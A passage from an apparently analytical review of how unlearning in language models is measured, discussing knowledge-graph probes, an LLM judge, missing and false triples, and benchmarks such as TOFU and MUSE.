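Some of the highest scores probably arose because unlearning damaged the model's ability to answer the test's questions. After SCRUB had trained Llama on questions, the model changed its answer to more than 85 per cent of the neighbouring triples. But it scored 0.638 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 0.633 before unlearning, and a model that had lost most of its knowledge couldn't have done that. Llama had more likely lost the ability to answer the kind of question on which SCRUB had trained it. Wei and colleagues found that such models sometimes gave none of the three permitted answers. The search keeps only confident Yes answers, so a model that never answers Yes leaves an empty subgraph and gets a nearly perfect score.

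Local consistency should expose this problem, but may not always do so. NPO with LoRA got the best score on Llama among the runs with local consistency above 0.8. The model kept only 6 per cent of its supporting triples, yet gave the same answers as before to 94 per cent of the neighbouring ones. This may be precise unlearning, but a model that stopped answering Yes to almost everything could produce a similar result if it had answered No or Unknown to most of the neighbouring triples from the start.

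The same method with the same settings scored only 0.004 on Qwen. The selection rule chose the third round for Llama and the first for Qwen, so the two models also received different amounts of training. Wei and colleagues conclude that no method consistently combined effective unlearning with little damage to other knowledge.

The paper also says that when a model keeps its knowledge of the neighbourhood, it keeps most of the supporting subgraph too. This is much truer of Qwen than of Llama. In ten of the Llama runs with a local consistency above 0.8, the model lost more than half of its supporting triples. After gradient ascent on sentences, Llama had lost 74 per cent of these triples, but the targets were only about 8 per cent less inferable. The surviving paths may have been enough to support the targets, or the model may have affirmed supporting triples that it had previously rejected,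 which the share of triples kept does not count.

The methods looked more effective when Wei and colleagues lowered the entropy threshold for accepting triples, because the stricter filter removed weak evidence that the judge would otherwise have used. Training for more rounds widened the gap between the two scores as long as the model's other knowledge survived. Larger forget sets eventually caused enough damage to narrow the gap, because the supporting facts disappeared along with the targets.

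### An architecture firm and its building

One target concerned B+H Architects, a firm that YAGO3-10 credits with creating Brookfield Place, an office complex in Toronto. Two other triples link the firm to the building through a property company:

| Triple | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| (B+H Architects, created, Brookfield Place) | 0.252 | 1.127 |
| (B+H Architects, is known for, Brookfield Office Properties) | 0.134 | 0.512 |
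| (Brookfield Office Properties, owns, Brookfield Place) | 0.110 | 0.441 |

After unlearning, the target's entropy is above the limit of 1 bit, so a test of the target alone counts it as forgotten. The model also became less sure of the other two triples, but their entropies are still well below the limit. The judge could still infer from them that the firm created the building.

The inference is reasonable but far from certain. A large property company owns many buildings and hires many architects, so a firm known for working for the company may not have designed this one. Another of the researchers' examples has a similar weakness. The model unlearned that Bridgewater Township is in Somerset County, New Jersey, but retained the facts that it borders Bernardsville and that Bernardsville is in Somerset County. Neighbouring towns are often, but not always, in the same county.

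Other examples are barely inferences, because the model still expressed much the same connection through another relation. It no longer affirmed that the footballer Alexander Morten played for Wanderers F.C., but it still affirmed that he "works at" Wanderers F.C. It also no longer affirmed that Robyn Miller works at the games company Cyan Worlds, but it still affirmed the odd claim that he "edited" it.

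Such near-repetitions are very common in YAGO3-10. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2020) reports that *is affiliated to* makes up 35 per cent of the training triples and *plays for* another 30 per cent. It also found that, for 2,561 of the 5,000 triples set aside for testing, the training data contains a triple that joins the same two entities by a relation with nearly the same meaning. If the 200 unlearning targets followed the same proportions, about 130 of them would use *is affiliated to* or *plays for*.

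Part of the gap between the two scores may therefore come from rewordings of the target rather than from separate facts that imply it. The unlearning has failed in both cases, because the information is still available, but the remedies differ. A developer can fix rewordings by training the model to forget the target in several forms. To break a chain of facts such as the one through Brookfield Office Properties, the developer has to choose another true fact for the model to forget.

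### Can the judge be trusted?

Wei and colleagues compared the judge with people on 50 targets. They hid random parts of the subgraphs to vary the strength of the evidence, had the judge rate each one three times, and gave the same instructions to three PhD students. The average ratings of the judge and the students correlated strongly. The researchers also read the judge's explanations and found no use of outside knowledge. This is some evidence that the judge relied only on the subgraphs, but a model's explanation doesn't always include everything that influenced its answer.

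Human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. One subgraph of 47 triples included the target itself, that Gmina Cybinka is in Słubice County in Poland. The model affirmed it with an entropy of only 0.011 bits. The judge gave the subgraph a 5, but the human rating was 0, apparently because the raters overlooked that triple among the others.

The judge did worse in the Mooresville example. The target correctly places the town in Iredell County, North Carolina, as NCpedia's *North Carolina Gazetteer search* confirms. The human rating of 4 relied on the chain of three false triples through Mecklenburg County and Pineville.

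The judge overlooked this chain and gave a rating of 1. It found only another chain, in which Concord is the capital of Mecklenburg County and is located in Iredell County. Those two triples are also false, because Mecklenburg's seat is Charlotte and Concord is in Cabarrus County. The judge correctly reasoned that a county doesn't have to lie where its capital lies, and rejected this chain. But it misread the entropy scale. Its instructions class 0.25 to 0.50 bits as "confident", yet it described one triple at 0.465 as "less confident" and another at 0.268 as "very confident".

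The search also turned up other false triples. In one chain, the model placed Benjamin Butler, a nineteenth-century politician, in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. It then listed Portsmouth as the creator of Grassroots Campaigns, a modern canvassing company, and the company as an affiliate of the Greenback Party, which had disappeared by 1900. The judge dismissed this chain as weak and relied on a triple that directly recorded Butler's participation in the party.

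A false triple can also decide the judge's verdict. One target was that Emad Hamdy was born in the Egyptian city of Sohag. The model's triples gave his birthplace as Sohag Governorate, the surrounding province, and, with near certainty, placed the province inside the city. The judge accepted the second triple, as its instructions required, and concluded that he must have been born in the city. In fact the city is inside the province, so the province alone leaves many other possible birthplaces.

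Unlike the judge, a person who looked at a map would see that Mecklenburg County isn't inside Pineville, and would probably distrust the rest of the chain. The subgraph therefore contains less usable evidence for that person than it does under the judge's rules.

But a person can also look up facts that the model has lost. Suppose the model had forgotten who owns Brookfield Place but still connected B+H Architects with Brookfield Office Properties. The judge would have only half of the chain, while a person could look up the owner and complete it. Restricting the judge to the model's own triples isolates what the model contributes, which is useful for comparing unlearning methods, but it doesn't measure what someone with internet access could infer.

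### A mistake in the list of relations

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues give what they call the complete list of YAGO3-10's 37 relations. The list omits *created* and *owns*, which appear in the B+H example. It also omits *edited*, *has neighbour*, *has capital* and *participated in*, which appear in their other examples.

At least part of this is an error in the list. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* also counts 37 relations in YAGO3-10, including *has neighbour*. The printed list has 37 entries but omits *has neighbour*, so at least one of its entries can't belong to the dataset. *Owns* and *participated in* also appear in a table of relations for the larger YAGO knowledge base from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, but this doesn't prove that both are in the YAGO3-10 extract.

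The mistake probably didn't affect the scores. The subgraphs in the examples contain the omitted relations, so the program must have queried them. But the mistake casts doubt on the inference patterns the appendix gives as illustrations. One of these goes from *was born in* to *has place of birth*, which can occur in YAGO3-10 only if the dataset has both relations. Anyone who rebuilt the test from the printed list would also get different subgraphs. For example, they wouldn't ask whether Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place, so they would lose the path that made the B+H example a failure.

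### Which gaps can the search fill?

The search can find links missing from YAGO3-10, as long as both entities are listed and close enough together. Suppose the knowledge base records that Rossi plays for Juventus and, wrongly, that Juventus is in Milan, but has no direct link between Juventus and Turin. If Turin is within three hops by another route, the program can query the model on whether Juventus is in Turin and add the triple if the output is Yes. Wei and colleagues search whole neighbourhoods, not just the links YAGO3-10 lists, partly to allow for such omissions.

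The program can't query the model about an entity that YAGO3-10 doesn't list. If the extract had no entry for Brookfield Office Properties, the program would not find the path from the architects to their building, however strongly the model encoded both triples. The extract keeps only well-documented entities, so it leaves out many relatives, colleagues and small companies that could complete a path.

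Missing relation types are an equal obstacle. Neither the printed list nor the examples contain a relation for siblings, so a model may know that two listed people are brothers, but the program has no question that would reveal it. A similar relation might capture part of the fact, as *works at* did for Morten's connection with his club, but often the list has no similar relation.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reference graphs "may themselves lack certain entities or relationships" that the model has encoded, and that the search may miss relevant facts. They add that many developers keep their training data secret, so a model's knowledge may differ from any public reference graph in ways that researchers can't easily check. Extending the neighbourhood from three hops to four or five would give the program more candidates, but they would all still come from the same 123,182 entities.

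## Why do missing facts distort the result, and in which direction?

A wider search can't add an entity that the knowledge base lacks, and every test that starts from a list is similarly limited. Let K be the set of facts on the list and M the set of facts that the model knows. (Wu and colleagues use K for the model's own facts.) Even a perfect probe of the whole list finds only the overlap, K ∩ M, which excludes the listed facts that the model doesn't know. The test doesn't cover the rest of the model's knowledge, M \ K, and we can't tell how large it is from the answers about listed facts.

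This is the availability bias that Hu and colleagues identified in attempts to measure how much a model knows. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) also states that tests built on benchmarks "cannot reveal knowledge outside the benchmark's scope". The effect on an unlearning score is harder to work out. Unless a source is named, the examples below use invented numbers, and the conclusions are inferences, not published findings.

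Wei and colleagues reduce the problem by also asking about triples that the knowledge base doesn't list but that combine entities and relations it does. If C is the set of all triples they could ask about, they obtain C ∩ M. C is much larger than K, but it still contains no entities or relations missing from the knowledge base.

### One surviving path is enough

Suppose a model holds four paths from which someone could infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, one each through their father Arthur, their mother Molly, and their brothers Fred and George. The reference graph lists all but the path through George. An unlearning method removes the sibling fact itself and completely breaks the three listed paths, but leaves the path through George intact.

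If a broken path scores 1 and an intact one scores 0, the average is 1.00 over the listed paths and 0.75 over all four. Even 0.75 is misleading, because the model still outputs that George is a brother of both, and that path alone is enough to recover the fact. The average would also be 0.75 if all four paths had lost three-quarters of their strength, and then an outsider might not be able to use any of them.

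Wang and colleagues define complete deep unlearning as weakening every verified path, but their path-based score averages over the listed paths. A model can therefore score well while one path remains strong, even when the list is complete. Researchers could report the strongest surviving path alongside the average, which would reveal this kind of failure if George were on the list.

When the verdict is strictly pass or fail, missing paths can only cause false passes. If all four paths are below the threshold, any three of them are too, so leaving one out never turns a pass into a failure.

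### Small gaps add up

A path is complete only if every fact on it is listed. *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption* (Yang, Lin and Zhang, 2022) makes a similar point about questions with several conditions. If someone asks a knowledge base which Canadians have won the Turing Award, the answer omits any winner whose citizenship is missing, even if the award is listed.

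Suppose a target has four separate supporting paths of three facts each, and each fact is listed with probability p, independently of the others. A given path is complete with probability p³, and all four are complete with probability p¹².

| Chance that a fact is listed | One path is complete | All four paths are complete |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
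| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

A list with 80 per cent of the facts therefore contains all four paths only 7 per cent of the time, but at least one of them 94 per cent of the time. The researcher will usually have a path to test and no obvious sign that others are missing.

Real gaps aren't independent. If George has no entry, every triple about him is missing, and some relations, such as family ties, have far more gaps than others. Paths can also share facts. In an extreme case, the three facts on each path are always listed or missing together. With the same 80 per cent of facts listed, each path is then complete with probability 0.80, and all four are complete with probability 0.41. If all twelve facts are listed or missing together, the list is complete 80 per cent of the time and contains none of the paths the other 20 per cent. Clustered gaps make complete lists more common, but an incomplete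 list may miss nearly everything about a target.

Testing unlisted links between listed entities reduces the loss. Suppose that 20 per cent of the facts are missing and that this testing can recover three-quarters of them. Coverage then rises from 80 to 95 per cent, and the chance of having all four paths rises from 7 to 54 per cent if the remaining gaps are independent. But the remaining gaps involve missing entities and relations, and these gaps are the most likely to cluster.

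Wu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to build a test from a real knowledge base. They found only a few scattered cases in which one fact followed from others, and blamed both the gaps in the knowledge base and the difficulty of finding a prompt that reveals whether a model holds a fact. If a prompt fails to reveal even one fact that the model holds, the whole path drops out of the test, just as it would if that fact were missing from the knowledge base.

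### Average scores can err either way

It is tempting to conclude that gaps always make unlearning look more successful than it was. That holds for the strict verdict but not for an average. For one target, let c be the share of its paths that are listed, v the average weakening of the listed paths, and h the average weakening of the hidden ones. The reported score is v, while the score over all the paths would be cv + (1 − c)h. The difference is

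error = (1 − c)(v − h).

In the Weasley example, the error is 0.25 × (1 − 0), or 0.25. If the hidden paths weaken as much as the listed ones, the error is zero, however short the list is. If they weaken more, the reported score is too low.

The listed paths can then represent the missing ones, as long as being listed has nothing to do with how hard a path is to remove. Facts in a public knowledge base aren't a random sample of what a model knows, since they tend to concern well-documented subjects. But the evidence is mixed on whether popular facts are harder to remove than rare ones, so the direction of the error is unclear.

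Missing facts can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose one method weakens all four paths by 0.85, and another breaks the three listed paths but leaves the unlisted fourth intact. The second method scores higher on the listed paths, 1.00 to 0.85, but lower across all four, 0.75 to 0.85.

The judge-based score of Wei and colleagues is more likely to be too high. Before unlearning, the model usually affirms the target with confidence, so the judge gives a 5 whether or not any supporting paths are listed. After the target is removed, the rating depends on the paths. If the graph contains only one uncertain path, the judge's instructions call for a 3, and the score is (5 − 3)/5, or 0.4. But if the missing facts would add several confident paths, the rating with the full set may stay at 5, making the correct score 0.

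Missing facts can also hide a partial success when the model was unsure of the target before unlearning. One of Wei and colleagues' targets, that the footballer Voldemārs Plade was affiliated with the club Rīgas FK, had an entropy of 0.862 bits, which the judge's scale classes as "not confident". Such a triple gets a rating of 3 alone, but can get a 5 with several supporting paths. Suppose the list omits those paths, and unlearning destroys them without affecting the target. The rating stays at 3 and the score is 0, whereas with a full list the rating would have fallen from 5 to 3, for a score of 0.4.

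Wei and colleagues came close to testing the effect of missing facts when they tightened the entropy filter, which raised the scores. They warn that leaving out weaker supporting triples can substantially overstate how well unlearning worked. However, the stricter filter also applies to the target fact. If the target's entropy rises from 0.3 to 0.7 bits, it still counts as known under a limit of 1 bit but as forgotten under a limit of 0.5, so some of the increase in scores may be unrelated to supporting facts. A more direct experiment would delete listed entities at random and recalculate the scores.

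### Using one list for both removal and testing

The listed and hidden paths are most likely to differ when the same list guides both the unlearning and the test. The method then trains on the same facts that the test later checks, so v rises. Facts missing from the list are neither trained on nor tested, so h rises only if the training happens to affect them too.

How far the training spreads to other facts depends on the method. Wang and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Qwen3.5 27B using only the target facts. Their path-based score, which covers only supporting facts, was still 0.80 when they updated all the parameters, but 0.11 with LoRA. When they added selected supporting facts to the forget set, the scores were 0.93 and 0.79. As a rough guide, if the target-only scores are used as h and the later scores as v, and a quarter of the paths are again hidden, the error is about 0.03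 with full training and 0.17 with LoRA.

Wei and colleagues' test largely avoids this problem because their forget sets contained only the targets. Wang and colleagues did train on supporting facts, but they found these by searching the model and took the test facts from a separate graph of the novels. Their test could therefore detect paths that the search had missed, which wouldn't have counted against the score if they had tested only the paths from the search. As the number of targets rose from 50 to 200, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.73, and they suggest that lower coverage of the additional targets may be part of the reason. A larger forget set may also be harder to unlearn.

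Wang and colleagues used the same Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, when making both lists, so the lists weren't fully independent. Any fact the model missed both times would be left out of both the removal and the test.

Comparing two separate lists also gives a rough estimate of how many paths both have missed, by the same reasoning as with the marked fish. Suppose a search finds 60 paths, a reference graph contains 80, and 48 are on both lists. The search found 48 of the reference's 80 paths, or 60 per cent. If it found the same share of all paths, there are 100 in total. The two lists together contain 92, so about eight are missing from both. If the lists tend to miss the same paths, more than eight are missing.

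### False triples that count as support

Some errors make unlearning look worse than it was. A search that tests every relation between thousands of entities will get some wrong answers. If a model wrongly answers Yes to 1 per cent of 111,000 questions, it produces 1,110 false triples. The search deletes most of these because they are not on any route to the target, but the rest can form paths that seem to support it.

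Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their probing may return incorrect facts, but they treat every triple that passes the filter as the model's knowledge, and any inference from those triples as something unlearning should prevent. Incorrect triples can add extra inference paths to the target. Before unlearning, these paths usually change little, because the target's rating is already near the maximum. Afterwards, they can keep the rating up and lower the measured success.

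Whether this is an error depends on the triple. The false chain about Mooresville would be a real leak if the model repeated it whenever someone asked, but not if the model affirmed it only in the test's own wording.

Searching for missing links can also introduce false ones. Including more entities or accepting less certain answers leaves fewer paths hidden but adds more spurious ones, and a stricter filter does the opposite. These errors push the score in opposite directions and may partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

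### Supporting facts that look like unrelated neighbours

Missing facts can also distort the measurement of side effects. Wei et al. and Wang et al. both sample neighbouring facts and exclude the supporting facts they have found, so the sample can include supporting facts they missed. If a method removes one of these, as deep unlearning may require, the test counts the removal as damage.

Suppose that three of 30 sampled neighbours are actually supporting facts. A method that removes only these three neighbours gets a local consistency of 0.90, while one that leaves them in place gets 1.00. With seven such facts, the first method would score 0.77. Wei and colleagues choose the last training round that scores above 0.8, so they would reject this round for an earlier one, if one qualified. The method would look more harmful than it is, and using the earlier round might also make it look less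 effective.

A neighbour can be mislabelled even when the list has no gaps. For example, Wei and colleagues' one-way search doesn't connect two spouses through their child. If the target is the marriage, both parent-child triples may be left out of the supporting subgraph and so be eligible as unrelated neighbours. The effect on their results was probably small, because they sampled an average of only ten neighbours per target from areas that can contain thousands of entities. The effect could be larger in a test that samples only the closest facts.

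Wu and colleagues avoid counting necessary removals as damage by first working out what a method needed to remove. A minimal deep unlearning set is a set of facts whose removal makes the target impossible to infer, and from which nothing could be left out. In the Weasley example with only Arthur and Molly, there are four such sets, because removing either triple breaks a parent's path. Wu and colleagues pick the set that the method came closest to removing in full. They then measure accuracy as the share of all other facts that the model still holds:

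accuracy = |(K \ U*) \ U| / |K \ U*|,

where K is now the model's knowledge before unlearning, U the facts that the method removed and U* the chosen minimal set. A method that removes exactly one minimal set scores 1. If it also removes the second triple about Arthur, that counts as damage, because breaking the path required only one.

This solution needs complete rules as well as complete facts. Without the rule that children of the same mother are siblings, no minimal set would include a triple about Molly, so removing such a triple would again count as damage.

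### True facts used as false examples

Researchers who need false triples may use plausible ones that the knowledge base doesn't list. Under the open-world assumption, some of these will be true. The consequences are best documented in link prediction, where a program ranks possible answers to a question and scores better the higher it ranks the listed ones.

Yang and colleagues trained such a program on an extract of the knowledge base Freebase and asked which sports were part of the 1956 Summer Olympics. The test had two expected answers, swimming and sailing, and the program ranked both fifth after the usual correction for other listed answers. The score, which is the average of 1 divided by each rank, was therefore 20 per cent. But the four answers ranked higher, including water polo and boxing, were also correct. Yang and colleagues found six missing answers among the first 30 predictions,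 and adding them to the expected answers raised the score to 82 per cent.

They also derived an approximation for the average score when answers are missing at random:

score ≈ (ln ℓ + ln β + ln(N + 2) + 0.577) / (β(N + 1)),

where N is the number of true answers, β the share of them that is missing, and ℓ the share that the program recognises. With 20 true answers, half of them missing, a perfect program scores only about 0.28, and one that recognises half of the answers scores about 0.22. Because the scores are so close together, random variation can put the weaker program ahead. The derivation assumes that whether an answer is missing has nothing to do with whether the program recognises it.

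In LAMA, Petroni and colleagues removed the other listed answers before ranking, but this doesn't solve the problem of missing facts. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) points out that nobody knows how many true answers are still missing after that correction.

Unlearning tests use false examples to choose and calibrate their probes, and to correct for a model's tendency to say Yes. The model in the earlier example accepts 80 per cent of true triples and 30 per cent of false ones, so it seems to know 71 per cent of the facts. If a tenth of the supposedly false triples are really true, it will accept about 35 per cent of that set, and the estimate falls to 69 per cent. The effect is small here, but it grows as more examples are mislabelled, which is more likely when the false examples are chosen to be plausible.

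In multiple-choice tests, a true option mislabelled as wrong can also make unlearning look more successful than it was. Suppose a question asks for Ron's brother and lists Fred as the right answer and George as a wrong one. If the model switches from Fred to George after unlearning, Wang and colleagues' scoring would count the path through Fred as broken, even though George is also Ron's brother and that fact still helps someone infer who Ron's sister is.

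One remedy is to label doubtful triples as unknown. Yang and colleagues describe a 2021 dataset in which Cao and colleagues sorted triples by hand into true, false and unknown. Cao and colleagues found that existing link-prediction models were poor at telling false triples from unknown ones. Wei and colleagues had people confirm that each of their 370 false triples was false. Checking by hand is practical for a few hundred examples, but not for the 111,000 questions that a full search around a single target might require.

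## Can researchers make a complete list by choosing the text?

Gaps in a list would matter much less if researchers controlled the source of the facts. Some researchers invent facts and train a model on them, so they know exactly what they added. Others choose a real text that the model was probably trained on, such as a series of novels, and try to extract every fact in it.

### Invented authors

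Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, invented 200 authors and taught two small language models facts about them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new text. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each author, 4,000 in all, and the fine-tuning ran through them five times. An unlearning method then has to remove the facts about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and leave the rest intact. Because the authors didn't exist, the models can't have learned about them in pretraining, the initial training on a huge collection of text.

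When GPT-4 invented authors without constraints, it gave most of them birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with words like "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". A model could guess such details without having learned anything about the authors. Maini and colleagues therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in advance, and supplied words from real book titles. But GPT-4 had to choose names that suited the author's birthplace, gender and birth year, so a model that has unlearned everything about an author may still guess details such as the country of birth from the name.

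When researchers plant the facts, they can measure a model's score before it learns them. Llama 2 7B's ROUGE-L recall on the questions was 0.36 before fine-tuning and 0.98 after, and Phi-1.5's was 0.44 before and 0.87 after. Much of the score before fine-tuning probably comes from answers that repeat the question. In an answer about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the words "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of" raise the score even if the genre that follows is wrong. A score of 0.36 after unlearning would therefore mean that Llama had lost all the planted facts, not that it had retained a third of them.

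Researchers can also afford the comparison that costs too much for a real model. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of each model on only the authors it was meant to keep. If unlearning works, the changed model should behave like this copy. They compared the two using a truth ratio for each question about the forgotten authors:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of the right answer.

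Maini and colleagues adjusted the probabilities for answer length, and reworded the right answer so that a memorised sentence wouldn't have an advantage. They then compared the two models' ratios with a statistical test. They counted a p-value above 0.05 as a sign of successful forgetting, since it meant the test had found no significant difference between the models.

None of the four methods tested reached 0.05 when removing two authors. This is a clear failure, because two authors have only 40 questions between them, and a test on so few can detect only large differences. With more authors to remove, some methods passed, but the resulting models were unusable and often produced gibberish.

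Later researchers have used TOFU widely, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes it as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. But its forget sets always contain everything about an author, so a method doesn't have to remove one fact while keeping others that might imply it. TOFU is therefore of little use for testing deep unlearning.

### Invented families

Wu and colleagues invented people to study this problem, after finding too few examples in real knowledge bases of facts that follow from others. Their data describe 100 people in a family network of up to four generations. The data include 400 family facts, using 11 relations such as *father*, *sister* and *niece*, and 300 facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. A set of 48 rules specifies which family facts follow from which. The researchers fine-tuned four models until the models had memorised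 the facts, so the list of planted facts was complete.

The main measure is recall, which shows how close a method came to deep unlearning. It uses the minimal deep unlearning sets, each of which is just large enough to make the target impossible to infer:

recall = largest value of |U ∩ U*| / |U*| over all minimal sets U*,

where U is the set of facts that the method removed. In the Weasley example, a minimal set contains the sibling fact, one triple about Arthur and one about Molly. A method that removes the sibling fact and a triple about Arthur, but nothing about Molly, has a recall of 2/3.

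A recall below 1 means that someone can still infer the target. If the removed facts made the inference impossible, they would contain at least one minimal set in full, and recall would be 1. Wu and colleagues report results for a recall of at least 0.8, so methods that reach this level haven't necessarily unlearned the target deeply.

Checking every minimal set could take too long, so the researchers generate a sample. A program starts with the target fact and finds every combination of facts that implies it. It removes one fact at random from each combination, then repeats both steps for each removed fact, since other facts might imply that one too. Finally, it restores any fact that didn't need to be removed. Repeating this with different random choices gave between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the target facts. The sample may miss the set that an unlearning method came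 closest to removing, so the reported recall can be too low but not too high.

Wu and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on 55 targets, one at a time. No method reached 0.8 in both recall and accuracy on any model. The best accuracy at a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, for gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B. The method therefore destroyed 23 per cent of the facts it should have kept, or about 160 out of nearly 700, to come close to deep unlearning of a single fact. Removing only the target destroyed far fewer. Most of the damage was to facts closely related to the target. On the two Llama models, accuracy after gradient ascent stayed above 0.8 for birth years, birthplaces and jobs, but was only about 0.6 for family facts.

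The list of planted facts is complete, but the 48 rules don't cover every way to infer one fact from another. People in the data nearly always have their father's surname, so Wyatt Ross's father is probably one of the few men called Ross. Birth years narrow the choice further, and children usually share a birthplace with a parent. None of the rules covers these clues, so an unlearning method could reach a recall of 1 while an outsider could still make a very good guess at who his father is.

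Two of the ten printed rules for inferring that someone is A's child are also wrong. One says that if C is A's child and B's wife, then B is A's child, which would make a son-in-law a son. The other makes the same mistake with daughters-in-law. The errors may be only in the printed table, because it also omits a correct rule that appears earlier in the paper, that if a woman's husband is a child's father, the child is hers. If the program used the wrong rules, it would sometimes have required methods to remove facts that don't support the target.

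### Do planted facts behave like facts from pretraining?

A model usually learns a real fact from many texts that mention it among other things, but it learns a planted fact from a few passes over a short sentence. If the model stores the two kinds of fact differently, unlearning results for one may not apply to the other.

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, trained models on the same facts in different wordings and compared how well they could then remove those facts. They used facts about TOFU's fictitious authors and a version of the family data that they count as 862 facts. They trained some models on one sentence per fact, others on three wordings of each fact, and others on short biographies in which each fact appeared among many others.

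The wording affected how well the models learned the facts. After training on one sentence per fact, Llama 2 7B gave the right answer an average probability of 0.95 when completing the training sentences about families, but only 0.47 when those sentences were reworded. Training on three wordings per fact raised the average for reworded sentences to 0.68. A planted fact can therefore be closer to a memorised sentence than to something the model can use freely.

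To measure unlearning, the researchers recorded how quickly a model lost the target facts and how quickly it lost the others. They combined these rates into a score that is 0.5 when the model loses both at the same rate, and higher when it loses the targets faster. The table shows the scores for gradient ascent on the family data, when the forget set contained several new wordings of each target.

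| How the model learned the facts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence per fact | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Three wordings per fact | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Biographies | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Biographies, removing whole people | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Separate sentences joined into one text | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Facts from biographies were the hardest to remove selectively. Gradient ascent scored just below 0.5, which means it destroyed the other facts slightly faster than the targets. Removing everything about a person helped, as did writing each fact as its own sentence within the longer text. The difficulty therefore seems to come from sentences that mix facts to remove with facts to keep.

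Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri report that unlearning a fact was easier when the model had learned it from several wordings. Several wordings matched or beat a single wording in 44 of 48 results, but these come from 24 comparisons, each scored on two measures, and many of the differences are only a few hundredths. Mixing facts together has a larger and more consistent effect.

In real text, a well-known fact appears in many wordings, which may make it easier to remove, but usually in paragraphs full of other facts, which makes it harder. On this evidence, tests that plant facts in separate sentences probably make unlearning look easier than it would be for facts learned from ordinary prose. But all these models learned the facts by fine-tuning. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri leave facts from pretraining to future work, because developers rarely disclose their training text and pretraining a model on a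 controlled collection would cost too much.

Planting facts also changes the model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, warns about catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses some of what it had learned as it trains on something else. Recently planted facts may be fragile, so an unlearning method could get credit for a loss that any further training would have caused. Researchers could check this by training another copy of the model for just as long on unrelated text.

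Fine-tuning can also make the model lose older knowledge. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes a test on the identifiers of terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary in biology. The model had 43 identifiers right before fine-tuning and began to get 24 of them wrong as it trained. This was much more likely for terms that were not in the training data. A test with planted facts is therefore run on a model that has already lost an unknown part of its earlier knowledge, including facts that might have supported a real target.

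Failures on planted facts are still informative. If a method can't remove a cleanly worded family fact without also losing a fifth of the others, researchers have little reason to expect better results on facts from a newspaper. Success is weaker evidence of how the method would perform on knowledge from pretraining.

### Questions drawn from the forget and retain texts

Researchers can start with a real text, instead of inventing facts, and list what it contains. *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called HANKER that does this for the text a model should forget. They applied it to MUSE, a benchmark with one collection of news articles and another of books. MUSE comes with a version of Llama 2 7B trained on both the text to forget and the text to keep. Jiang and colleagues point out that MUSE has only 100 test questions.

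HANKER first uses an extraction model to turn the forget and retain texts into graphs of triples. It then deletes from the forget graph every triple that also appears in the retain graph. Finally, another model, DeepSeek-V3, writes up to five questions about each remaining triple, using the original passage as a guide.

| | News | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Triples in the forget text | 24,763 | 41,123 |
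| After removing shared triples | 16,912 | 27,254 |
| Questions | 69,609 | 111,855 |
| Share of triples judged accurate | 76% | 61% |
| Share of answers consistent with the passage | 91% | 84% |

Jiang and colleagues estimated the last two rows by hand-checking 100 passages from each collection. The answers are better than the triples, probably because DeepSeek-V3 could also read the passage. The program covers every triple in its graph, but nobody measured how many facts in the text the extraction missed.

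HANKER's longer list of questions makes unlearning look much less successful than MUSE's does. Jiang and colleagues report that HANKER found up to 1,242 times as many remembered answers in the original news model as MUSE did. Much of this difference reflects the number of questions, which is about 700 times as high. The change after unlearning is more informative. On MUSE's questions, one version of gradient ascent reduced the number of answers that contained all the expected words from 33 to 18, or by 45 per cent. On HANKER's, the number fell from 4,688 to 3,702, or by 21 per cent. When a separate model judged whether the answers had the right meaning, the falls were 84 per cent on MUSE's questions and 8 per cent on HANKER's.

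### Facts that appear in both texts

About a third of the triples in each forget text also appeared in the retain text. A model shouldn't be penalized for knowing a fact it is supposed to learn from the retain text. Jiang and colleagues tested how much this matters by scoring the news models with and without the shared facts.

Removing the shared facts cut the number of questions by 45 per cent, from 126,224 to 69,609. It cut the number of remembered answers by 71 to 73 per cent, counting only answers that contained all the expected words. The models were therefore about three times as likely to give all the expected words when asked about a shared fact as when asked about one of the other facts. Average ROUGE scores were 20 to 26 per cent higher with the shared facts included.

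The paper draws opposite conclusions from this. Its abstract says that shared facts inflate the measured amount of memorised knowledge, but a later passage says that they make unlearning look more effective. The abstract must be right, because unlearning looks less effective when a model gives more of the supposedly forgotten answers.

The counts also don't match perfectly. The 7,851 triples removed from the news graph would account for 56,615 questions, or about seven each, although the instructions allowed at most five. Perhaps the program wrote new questions each time the same fact appeared in another passage. Jiang and colleagues also say their matching is approximate, so some shared facts probably remain.

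*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises the wider problem that tests are designed as if the forget and retain sets were separate and independent. If they aren't, successful unlearning may be impossible, because removing the forget set damages the retain set, and preserving the retain set brings back the forget set.

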